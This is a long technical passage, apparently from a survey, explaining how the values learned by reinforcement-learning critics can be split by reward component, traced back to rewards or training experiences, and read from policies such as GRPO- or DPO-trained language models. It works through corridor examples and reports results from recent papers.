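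They added component values to soft actor-critic, a widely used method that also rewards the policy for staying random. Across eight simulated control tasks, the simplest version did clearly worse than the original. It did slightly better than the original once they added the corrected minimum and a method for balancing components whose updates to the shared network conflict. Splitting the value into components therefore need not reduce performance, but it makes the learning problem harder.

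In a simulated moon lander, the breakdown exposed two errors. The component for a successful landing stopped changing near the end of each episode, because the simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward and the agent's inputs did not show how long it had been waiting. Adding an input for the time since the agent stopped moving largely fixed the prediction. The component for crashing was sometimes positive, which cannot be correct because a crash only ever brings a penalty. Anyone can recognise this unsupported value from its sign, without running any rollouts.

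Forcing the crash component to stay negative made the predictions easier to read but did not change how well the agent learned to land. A good policy is therefore not evidence that the component values are right. If the food value is 0.3 too high and the water value is 0.3 too low, the total is correct and the agent behaves well, but anyone reading the separate values will misjudge how much reward the agent expects from each source.

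A large component may also have no effect on the choice of action. If every action brings the same 10 units of food, the food component cannot favour one action over another. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by removing it and checking how much the direction of the next policy improvement changes. In a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, when the robot mostly stood still. Starting that penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raising it gradually got the robot walking sooner.

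### Successor features

Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend the same idea to things that may not have been rewarding during training. The designer chooses a list of features φ (phi) that describe what happens on each step, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent then learns the expected discounted total of each feature:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

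Multiplying ψ (psi) by the weights gives Q(s, a). Suppose the corridor has a drink on the step out of B and food at the exit, and the features are food, water and steps taken. The stored list for A is 0.81 for food, 0.9 for water and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for steps. If food is worth 1, a drink 0.5 and a step 0, A is worth 1.26. If the reward for each step then changes to −0.1, A is worth 1.26 − 0.271 = 0.989, and the agent can calculate this without taking another step.

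The choice of features determines how much detail the critic keeps. With one feature per state, ψ is the successor matrix. With one feature per kind of reward, it is a component critic, and with the total reward as the only feature, it is an ordinary value function.

All these versions store values that describe the old policy, a limit that Jensen's experiment with the successor matrix illustrated earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since changing the weights does not show what the agent would achieve after learning a new policy for the new weights.

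As a partial remedy, Barreto and colleagues store successor features for several policies, evaluate all of them under the new weights, and take the action with the highest value. This helps only if at least one stored policy already leads to the rewards that now matter.

### Robots and subgoals in 2025 and 2026

Robot controllers often have ten or more reward terms, such as speed, balance and energy use, so they are an obvious place to use component critics. Recent results suggest that the separate values help mainly when another part of the system uses them.

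In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) modified proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method in robotics. They gave the critic one head per reward term and used each head to compute a separate update for the actor. When two updates conflict, so that following one would undo part of the other, their method removes the conflicting part and prioritises updates that serve the task over ones that only encourage tidy movement.

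They compared three versions with PPO on 13 standard tasks and two custom ones. In the custom tasks, a humanoid robot had to run or throw while meeting extra demands on style. The table shows the average change in reward, as a percentage of the midpoint between the two scores.

| Version | Standard tasks | Custom tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads only | +2.1% | −12.0% | +0.2% |
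| Conflicts removed, all terms equal | +4.8% | −17.3% | +1.9% |
| Conflicts removed, task terms first | +4.6% | +41.2% | +9.5% |

Separate heads alone made almost no difference overall. The gain came from using priorities to resolve conflicts, which requires tracking which update came from which reward. Most of that gain came from the running task, and training took up to 54 per cent longer on some tasks.

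Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, report larger improvements with only two heads, one for completing the task and one for grasping. Compared with a leading earlier method, their system raised the success rate from 60 to 80 per cent for moving a tennis ball, from 60 to 90 for a banana, from 0 to 55 for a metal pot, and from 25 to 95 for blocks handled by a simulated humanoid. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. The system also had an extra reward for grasping and a different way of training the gripper. Li and colleagues did not test the effect of using two heads separately from these changes, so the heads may account for only part of the improvement.

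*VADAR*, by Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026), divides a single task into stages and trains a critic with one value per subgoal, such as each step of loading a dishwasher. The policy learns to maximise a weighted sum of the values for the remaining stages, without ever receiving a subgoal. On three long simulated kitchen tasks, this was the only method that learned to load the dishwasher reliably, and its success rate at soaking a pan was nearly twice that of the best alternative.

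Two further tests bear on whether the separation itself matters. Saxena and colleagues trained an ordinary critic on the sum of the subgoal rewards, and it failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks. They also froze a policy that had learned by imitation, let it propose four actions at a time, and had a critic pick one. Success at arranging tea rose from 23 to 55 per cent with the subgoal critic, but stayed at 23 with a critic trained only on the final reward. Success at hanging up a tool rose from 32 to 77 per cent with the subgoal critic and to 44 per cent with the final-reward critic.

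Munn and colleagues found that separate heads add almost nothing, but they used different tasks. Many robot control rewards arrive at every step. In the kitchen task, the final reward is hundreds of steps away, and a value for a nearby subgoal gives the network something it can learn much earlier. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the heads share what they learn through the common network, but have not shown this directly.

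In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) handle routes of any length by giving the critic one subgoal at a time as an input. Each component of the value stops earning reward once the agent reaches its subgoal, and they prove that the component values still add up exactly to the value of the whole route. Across five simulated movement tasks with 30 runs each, the method had the best average success rate, although adding subgoal rewards to the total reward did slightly better on two of the tasks. The subgoals came from a handmade planner, and training takes more computation as the number of subgoals grows.

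A system that only needs to act well may not need a separate value for each reward. *Momba*, by Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), trains one policy to handle any weighting of several rewards, with the weights as an extra input. It builds on CAPQL, an earlier method whose critic stores a value for each reward, but uses a critic of the weighted total instead. Štafa and colleagues reason that the separate values affect the policy only through their weighted sum. Momba did better than CAPQL across seven control tasks, but it also has a more modern network and predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the separate values.

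Querying such a critic about one reward at a time does not recover each reward's share of the value. At the fork, it would value the start of the food branch at 0.81 with all the weight on food, and the start of the water branch at 0.729 with all the weight on water. These values belong to two different plans, so adding them would repeat the mistake of the agent that never moved.

### What the components leave out

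The designer has to define the reward components before training starts. Van Seijen and colleagues note that a reward function can be split in infinitely many ways, and the critic keeps only the distinctions its designer made. If berries and bread both count as "food", a component critic is no better prepared for a batch of spoiled berries than an ordinary critic is. The components may also reflect how the designer built the reward more than what the task is for. Several of the moon lander's components were small bonuses for being upright, slow or near the pad. The designers had added these to help it learn, and they kept a large influence on its decisions throughout training.

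Each component value is still a single number, so a food value does not show where or when the food will come. Splitting values by place or time requires other methods.

Separate averages also don't record whether rewards come together. Suppose one exit gives either food or water, with equal chances, and another gives both half the time and nothing otherwise. With either exit, C has a food value of 0.5 and a water value of 0.5. The exits are equally good for an agent that adds the two values. But if food and water are only worth something together, as a meal worth 1, then C is worth 0 with the first exit and 0.5 with the second. An agent can't calculate this difference from the two stored values, because they are the same in both cases.

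One solution, from Zhang and colleagues, is to learn how the returns from different rewards vary together. Their critic predicts the joint distribution of these returns, so it could distinguish the two exits, and it outscored the Hybrid Reward Architecture in their experiments on Atari games. But it still picks actions by the expected sum. A designer could instead make "meal" its own component, because a component can depend on the state in any way. The values then add up again, but the value of a meal isn't divided between food and water.

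## Tracing a trained critic's values back to their rewards

Without a component critic, anyone who wants to know where a trained critic's value came from has to work backwards. They might be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers.

Suppose the agent in the three-room corridor has learned the correct values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, from an exit that gives food. Someone then removes the food, and the agent has not been back since.

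| Question | Answer for room A | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which rewards will follow from here? | None | The policy, and a model or new experience of the corridor |
| Which rewards does the estimate imply? | A reward of 1 on the step out of C | The values, the discount factor and the transitions |
| Which training experiences produced the estimate? | The earlier trips that ended in food | A log of the training |

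### What the values alone cannot show

Yau and colleagues claim that nobody can recover an agent's intended outcome after training. They base this claim on the undiscounted example with two branches, in which the agent goes up or down twice and only the second step gives a reward. Their theorem covers any environment with more than one best policy.

| First step | Second step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
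| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

The two routes end in different places, but both first steps have a Q-value of 2, and so do the two best final steps. Yau and colleagues point out that this rules out the shortcut of training a model to predict an agent's future from the Q-values of earlier agents. The model would receive the same input for two different futures.

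The argument holds if an observer has only the values, but observers often know more. Someone who also knows the transitions can tell that the 2 stored for going up first must come from the up–up ending, because the other ending on that branch earns only 1. They still can't tell which way the agent will turn at the fork, because that depends on how it breaks ties. If it always takes the first action on a fixed list, they can predict the whole route. If it chooses at random, each route has a 50 per cent chance, and no further information would improve the prediction.

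Without the transitions, the difficulty arises even when there is no tie, as in the four worlds with identical corridor values. A neural network's inner layers may also hold more information than the value it outputs, which is one reason researchers probe language models.

An observer can even explain some of an agent's behaviour without using its values. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, assume an observer who can only watch what the agent does. The observer describes each situation in a few simple statements, then counts how often the agent takes each action there and what happens next. The observer also proposes outcomes the agent might be pursuing, such as delivering soup, and calculates how well the agent's behaviour fits each one.

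This can help predict what the agent will do and explain how an action serves a proposed goal, but it can't show whether a critic overrated the soup. If nobody proposes the right goal, the behaviour may appear to have no purpose.

### Implied reward as a check on the critic

An observer who knows the transitions under a fixed policy can calculate the implied reward, r − ρ, directly from the critic's values:

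r_implied = V − γPV

For the corridor, with γ = 0.9, this gives

- A: 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0
- B: 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0
- C: 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1

The result, (0, 0, 1), correctly places the reward at the exit, but does not show whether it was food or water.

Comparing implied rewards with real ones can locate a fault. After someone empties the exit, all three values are too high, so rollouts from any room would show an error. But the implied reward differs from the real one only at C, where the change occurred.

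Implied rewards are the rewards that would make a critic's current values correct, and in a half-trained critic they can differ from the rewards the agent received. After three episodes with a learning rate of 0.5, the values of A, B and C were 0.10125, 0.45 and 0.875. The implied rewards are then about −0.30, −0.34 and 0.875, although the agent never received a penalty. The first two are negative because the reward has not finished spreading back, so the values of A and B are still lower than the values of the rooms after them would justify.

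In practice, an observer usually has to estimate the transitions. If the critic's values are correct but the observer uses an estimate P̂ instead of P, the calculation gives

V − γP̂V = r + γ(P − P̂)V

Any error in the estimated transitions therefore looks like a reward. If the observer's model gives B a 10 per cent chance of leading straight out of the corridor, the implied reward at B is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09 instead of 0.

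The size of this error depends on the differences between values, which can be much larger than the rewards. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the two possible next states are worth 100 and 90. Misjudging their probabilities by one percentage point causes an error of about 0.1, enough to hide a reward of that size.

The observer can also average V(s) − γV(s′) over recorded steps out of a state, without building a separate model. The recordings must come from the policy the critic is meant to evaluate. For a Q-learning critic, the observer instead averages Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′) over recorded uses of action a in state s, and any policy can supply the recordings. Neither average can be computed for states or actions missing from the recordings, and these are the ones offline critics are most likely to get wrong.

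### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' own solution is their table of discounted future visits, which they call a belief map. Its update is the rule for the successor matrix with actions added, so H(s, a) is a list with one entry for every state and action that might follow:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) marks the current state and action with a 1, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′.

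The proof that the map matches the Q-values is by induction. Both tables start at 0, so multiplying visits by rewards gives the correct Q-values at the start. Suppose this is still true before some update. Multiplying each part of the update by the rewards turns 1(s, a) into r, H(s′, a*) into Q(s′, a*) and H(s, a) into Q(s, a). The result is the Q-learning update, so the two tables still match afterwards.

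If the map starts with random entries, it may disagree with the critic's values at first. Neural networks start with random weights, so agreement is not guaranteed for them, although Yau and colleagues still found the networks' maps informative.

A belief map and the implied rewards can explain the same value differently. After three episodes in the corridor, A's entries in the map are 0.875 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10125 for C, while the correct discounted visits are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Multiplying the map by the real rewards, (0, 0, 1), gives A's value of 0.10125. Multiplying the correct visits by the implied rewards gives the same total:

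1 × (−0.30375) + 0.9 × (−0.3375) + 0.81 × 0.875 = 0.10125

The belief map combines real rewards with underestimated visits, while the other calculation combines real visits with penalties that never occurred. Both add up exactly, so an exact total does not prove that a breakdown is right. The belief map better explains how the estimate arose because it follows the updates that produced it.

The blackjack players illustrate why a belief map can differ from a forecast. Yau and colleagues examined a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5. Forward simulation plays the hand out repeatedly under the trained policy to show what would happen if the player took a card. The belief map shows the outcomes that contributed to the Q-value during training. For the poorly trained player, these included too many busts. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so the busts must have come from later cards and affected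 this hand's value through bootstrapping.

A mismatch can occur even when the agent has learned well. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Yau and colleagues divided the continuous states into 162 boxes. A simulation from one exact starting point always followed the same path, but the belief map spread its visits over many boxes because the agent could not distinguish starting points within a box.

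They also compared the maps for the best and second-best actions of a simulated taxi. In one state, the maps showed two different, equally good routes, so the tie in their theorem can occur in a trained agent. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was.

For the pole task's 324 Q-values, one for each box and action, a full belief map needs 324 × 324 entries, or about 105,000.

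### Splitting a value by time

Some methods start from an already trained agent. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces the critic's single output with a list of the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later rewards. These numbers sum to the Q-value.

In one example, a drone can go down to collect four coins worth 1 each or up to reach a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The discounted rewards at each time step are (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up, which shows that the drone prefers to go down because the coins arrive sooner.

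The first entry in the list learns from the reward just received. Each later entry learns from γ times the previous entry in the next state's list, and the final number collects whatever moves past the end. This method still bootstraps, but it moves each reward one place along the list instead of adding the rewards together. In the corridor, A's list would settle at (0, 0, 0.81). If a reward of 0.81 came on the next step instead, the list would be (0.81, 0, 0), but the ordinary value would be the same.

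Nobody can calculate the list from a finished Q-value, so Towers and colleagues retrained published agents for three Atari games. Each new network first learned from a million steps of data that the old agent had collected, then played for another four million steps while also learning to imitate the old agent. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 on Breakout (up from the old agent's 387), 1,444 on Space Invaders (up from 1,324) and 2,756 on Ms. Pac-Man (up from 2,433). Training was about 10 per cent slower than for an ordinary DQN agent.

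In one Space Invaders scene, the new agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits a game where it can shoot aliens only periodically. When each reward is either 0 or 1, the expected reward before discounting is also the probability of receiving it. With rewards of different sizes, an expected reward of 1 could mean a guaranteed reward of 1 or a 50% chance of a reward of 2.

These lists give the expected timing and size of rewards, but not their kind. They also describe the retrained agent, not the old one. The two agents' Q-values were close, but retraining could correct the error that a developer wanted to explain.

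### Forecasting events under a fixed policy

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate predictor for its policy. The predictor estimates the reward at each future step, or the probability of a named event such as refuelling.

It first learns totals over fixed numbers of steps. The target for a total over h steps is

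outcome now + γ × (total over h − 1 steps from the next state)

The expected outcome at a single step is the total through that step minus the total through the previous step, with the discount removed. The method can learn about actions that the policy would not choose, as long as the recorded experience includes them.

Each total bootstraps only on a shorter one, so no estimate can depend on itself. In the empty loop with a learning rate of 1, the k-step totals are correct after at most k sweeps. This holds even when γ is 1, where an ordinary critic would keep its unsupported value forever.

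Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a taxi that can run out of fuel. Traffic gives each move a 10 per cent chance of failing and wasting a unit of fuel. Starting with 10 units, the taxi would most likely collect its passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10, without refuelling. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18, a change of plan that could not be read from a pair of Q-values.

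The typical error below is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and exact probabilities. The largest errors are averages over 10 runs.

| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
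| Traffic | 0.016 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.022 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are trustworthy. The typical errors support this for most states, but the worst forecasts are badly wrong, especially for actions that the policy would not choose. Anyone asking why the taxi did not take another route has to rely on the forecasts for those actions.

The predictor does not use the agent's critic, so an observer can use it to test the critic. If it forecasts far enough ahead, the observer can estimate the unsupported value, much as with rollouts, by subtracting the sum of the discounted forecasts from the critic's value. An observer who can label new experiences could also define "food" and "water" as separate events and learn which of them room A leads to. This works for any reward components known in advance. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition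 for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that showing people component values helped them identify an agent's priorities.

### Replaying the training log

If a critic stores its values in a table, an observer can use a complete log of the updates to identify the training experiences behind a value, which forecasts don't reveal. The observer starts from the same initial table, changes part of the log, and reruns the updates to see how the value changes.

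In the corridor whose exit gave food, then water, then food, C ended with a value of 0.875. If the observer sets the water reward to 0 and replays the log, C ends at 0.625. Water therefore contributed 0.25, the same share that an outside observer would have tracked during training. If the observer deletes the whole water update instead, C ends at 0.75, a drop of 0.125. This drop is smaller because the water update had also halved the value left by the first food reward, and deleting the update removes that effect too.

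When the policy is fixed and all values start at 0, the shares found by zeroing rewards add up exactly to the stored value. In Q-learning they may not add up, because removing a reward can change which next action has the highest value.

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) used both kinds of replay on a simulated car that learned by tabular Q-learning. A bad experience was defined as an update with a dangerous event, such as a collision or leaving the road. One replay deleted all bad experiences from a stage of training, and the other kept them but removed their penalties. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal.

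| Training stage | All updates | Bad experiences deleted | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with four junctions | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Road with a pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In three other stages, the versions differed by at most two drives. In all three stages shown, removing only the penalties did at least as much harm as deleting the experiences, probably because the car still learned from the progress it made during a dangerous action but no longer learned that the action was dangerous.

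Irfan and colleagues then examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered policies failed. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences where deleting them or removing their penalties would make the original agent choose differently. They found such a group for every decision, and in 46 cases the agent switched to the failing policy's action. A single experience was enough for 25 decisions. Changing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never had this effect.

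In one case, the car steered left and braked instead of driving straight with the throttle open. The search found that driving straight from the same state had taken the car off the road in training episode 435. With that experience in the log, the chosen action's value was 6.14 higher than that of driving straight. Removing only the penalty reduced the difference to 0.48, and deleting the whole experience made the value of driving straight higher by 1.49.

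In 15 of the 46 groups, the bad experiences happened in the state that the rejected action led to, so bootstrapping must have carried their effect back to the decision. The replay recovered this link, which is not stored in the Q-values.

The evidence comes from one training run, and many of the car's choices on the full task were close to ties, so a small change could reverse them. Irfan and colleagues also did not test deleting an equal number of ordinary updates. The 75,614 bad experiences made up more than a fifth of the updates in the final stage, so the fall from 33 goals to 0 may partly reflect the number of updates removed.

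### Replay and retraining

An agent without a particular experience would also have behaved differently afterwards and collected different data. Rege (2026) proves in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that replaying fixed logs cannot in general reveal the effect of removing an experience and letting the agent continue learning. This holds even if the observer knows how likely every possible log was and how the altered agent would learn from each one. The observer also needs to know how the agent's changed behaviour would affect which log it collected.

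The two effects can have opposite signs. In Rege's example with two slot machines and two rounds, the first experience looks harmful under replay but helps the learner overall because it leads to better data in the second round. The difference is small when the learning rate is low and the agent keeps trying both machines. An observer can calculate the full effect from logged data if the agent influences its data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those actions are known, and the original agent could have produced all the relevant data.

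This result limits what replay can show about an agent's development, but not its use for tracing a stored value. The critic computed that value from the data it actually received, so a fixed log of that data is the right record for finding its source.

### Influence estimates for neural networks

Retraining a large network once without each experience would take far too long, so researchers estimate each experience's effect instead. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, did this for PPO, one training round at a time. They calculated how learning from each record would change the network's weights, and compared this with the change that would make a chosen action more likely or improve the return.

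The most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. An advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and PPO calculates it partly from the critic's values. On a small grid task, Hu and colleagues compared these estimates with averages from many rollouts and found that many of the estimates for harmful records had the wrong sign. When harmful records were filtered out, agents matched ordinary PPO in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. The scores are therefore useful for training, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not clearly correspond to what would have happened without a given record.

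*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effect across several rounds. It starts with the small change in the weights from leaving out one record, then calculates how each later update would enlarge, shrink or redirect that change. In a simulated moon lander, some records that looked harmful in the short term helped several rounds later.

To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed groups of records and retrained agents over two rounds, with new data in the second. On a simulated four-legged robot, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.19, compared with 0.06 for an older method that ignores later updates. On HalfCheetah it was 0.22, compared with 0.14. Including the effect on later data collection made almost no difference, but two rounds give such effects little time to build up.

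Correlations of about 0.2 are too weak to explain an individual decision with confidence. Even so, removing the records with the worst scores reduced the number of rollouts needed to match ordinary PPO by an average of 42.8 per cent across six tasks.

Both groups measured effects on the policy, not on a critic's value for a particular state. In 2020, Gottesman and colleagues had come closer to the second by looking for the recorded transitions that most affect an estimate of a policy's value. Their method uses a fixed dataset, which avoids the problem of changing data, but it explains an estimate made from that dataset, not a critic that learned while its agent was acting.

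## Where worth is stored when there is no critic

Some training methods never use a critic, and developers often delete the critic after training because the actor can choose actions without it. In either case, there are no critic values to trace, and whatever the system has learned about worth is in the actor.

### From critic to actor

Suppose an actor at a fork goes left or right with equal probability, and neither step gives a reward. The critic has stored a value of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right room. With γ = 0.9, its stored value for the fork is 0.45. A step to the left gives a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.45 = 0.45, and a step to the right gives −0.45.

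A common type of actor stores a score for each action, called a logit, and uses the softmax function to make each action's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. After a step to the left, the actor raises the logit for left by the product of the learning rate, the TD error and the probability of going right, and lowers the logit for right by the same amount. With a learning rate of 1, each logit changes by 0.225, and the probability of going left rises from 50 to 61 per cent. A reward of 0.9 on a step that ended the episode would have produced the same TD error and therefore the same change.

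The actor receives even less information than the critic stores. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the critic is exact, the average TD error after an action equals the action's advantage, Q − V. If the two rooms were worth 100 and 99 instead of 1 and 0, the errors at the fork would still be 0.45 and −0.45.

Now suppose the value of 1 was unsupported, and further training corrects all the critic's values to 0. Going left and going right then give equal TD errors, whose effects on the actor's preference cancel on average. The actor still goes left more often, although no stored value now favours left. A penalty for going left or a training bonus for random choices would gradually remove the preference. If training stops and someone deletes the critic, the preference remains because, like an animal's stimulus–response habit,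 it needs no stored value.

### How accurate language-model critics are

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the actor. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. PPO, an actor-critic method common in robotics, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at every token.

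To credit each token, PPO usually adds up TD errors with fading weights:

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

As in TD(λ), the credit depends most on the critic when λ is 0. When λ is 1, the credit is the observed return minus V at the current token.

*VinePPO* (2024) directly tests such a critic, using a maths model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 256 continuations from each step of a solution and treated the share that reached the right answer as the step's true value. They counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of this value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65 per cent during training. Estimates made by averaging fresh continuations, nine by default, were 70 to 90 per cent accurate throughout.

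The critic did much worse at comparing actions. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training. Yet it looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns.

A critic can do well on that measure just by giving easy questions higher values than hard ones. Suppose half the questions have a 90 per cent chance of success and half have a 10 per cent chance, and each step raises or lowers the chance by 10 percentage points. A critic that stores only each question's average explains 94 per cent of the variance in true values, but its value for a question stays the same whether a step is good or bad. This may partly explain what happened in the test. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, which the researchers attribute to memorised openings that resemble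 the training data.

Replacing the critic with averages of fresh continuations produced better models. The 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer training steps, and the 1.1-billion-parameter model in 9 times fewer. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so errors in the critic had been limiting the actor. These results come from fairly small models in 2024, and critics for larger models may be more accurate.

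### Training without a critic

REINFORCE needs no critic, because it credits each action with the return that follows. Shen and colleagues show that leaving out earlier rewards does not change the average update. If a language model's only reward comes at the end, every token gets the same credit, apart from any discounting.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training models to reason, also gives the whole response one score. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is

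A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. Training then pushes up the probability of every token in the right answer, including any false start the model later corrected, and pushes down every token in the others. Over many groups, tokens that make no difference should receive about as many pushes up as down.

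The group average is a rough estimate of the prompt's value, but GRPO uses it for one update and then discards it. The estimate comes from complete responses, so it cannot preserve unsupported value through bootstrapping, as the critic in the empty loop did. Training leaves behind a change in the network's weights that makes some tokens more likely in some contexts.

GRPO can still lose the source of a reward, because developers who use several rewards usually add them up before computing the advantage. A response's tokens get the same advantage whether the response earned 1 for a correct answer or 1 for tidy formatting.

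### Two rewards and six combinations

Adding the rewards and then normalising the total loses more than the record of which reward contributed what. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, such as correctness and format. Each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals if order doesn't matter.

| Totals of the two responses | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages with separate normalisation |
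|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO reduces the six pairs to two sets of advantages. A response that scores higher on both rewards gets no more credit than one that scores higher on only one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

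Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. This gives three sets of advantages and restores the difference between winning on one reward and winning on both. The total still does not show which reward a response won on, since winning on correctness alone and winning on format alone both give 0.71.

In larger groups, separate normalisation also gives more credit for rarer successes. Suppose that, of four responses, only the first is correct and only the second and third are well formatted. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each. Separate normalisation gives 0.63 to the correct response and 0.37 to each well-formatted one. The kind of reward now affects the size of the update, but each response still gets a single advantage.

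Liu and colleagues also say that their method gives non-zero advantages when three responses all have a total reward of 1 but reached it through different combinations of rewards. This is true of the advantages for each reward separately, but with two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards, they cancel when added. Each response gets exactly one of the two rewards, so its advantage for the second is the negative of its advantage for the first.

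A simpler remedy is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. This also separates the pair 0 and 2 from the pair 0 and 1, but in a test on calling software tools, the model trained this way did not learn the required format. Training with GDPO improved both correctness and format more than training with GRPO. On hard competition maths problems, GDPO raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3 per cent for one model and 2.3 per cent for another, and kept more responses short.

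The problem extends to continuous rewards. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images, with separate rewards for correctness, coverage and good writing. They prove that if the other responses in a group stay the same, a response's advantage under ordinary GRPO depends only on its total reward. A caption that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for coverage gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.5 for each, if their writing scores are equal. Normalising each reward separately can distinguish the two captions, but this method also adds the results before updating the model. By contrast, some of the multi-head critics for robots kept a separate update for each reward until conflicts between them were resolved.

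### Log-probabilities as values

There is a precise sense in which a policy can hold values without a critic. An agent is soft-optimal if it maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The temperature τ (tau) sets the size of the bonus. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), which gives

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

V(s) is τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), summed over all actions. Q and V both include future bonuses for randomness, so they differ slightly from ordinary expected returns.

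Suppose τ is 0.5 and the two actions at a fork have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.45. The agent chooses them with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. An observer who knows τ can recover the 0.45 gap between the Q-values by multiplying τ by the difference between the log-probabilities. The observer cannot recover the Q-values themselves, because adding 10 to both would leave the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities also don't show whether the better action leads to food or water.

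Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply this relation to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model or critic. The model starts as a copy of a reference model, π_ref, and the training discourages it from moving too far away. In the soft-optimal case, with β in the role of τ, each token satisfies

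β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is a TD error with γ = 1. A token can therefore become more likely either because it earns a reward or because it leads to a state with a higher value, and the change in its probability does not show which.

Suppose a response has two tokens, which earn rewards of 0 and 1. The prompt has a value of 0.6, and the state after the first token has a value of 0.9. Adding each token's reward to the value of the next state and subtracting the value of the current state gives 0 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for the first token and 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the second. If the rewards were 0.3 and 0.7 instead, and the state after the first token had a value of 0.6, the results would again be 0.3 and 0.1. The two reward functions would produce the same model as long as the rewards on other continuations changed to match.

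Over a whole response, the middle values cancel, so the sum is the total reward minus the value of the prompt, or 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The prompt's value is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can compare them without computing that value.

This reading assumes that both responses start from the same prompt and finish at an end state worth 0, and that adding a token always leads to one definite next state. It also assumes that people's preferences follow a standard statistical model, in which the chance of preferring a response depends on the difference in total reward, and that the trained model is soft-optimal for that reward.

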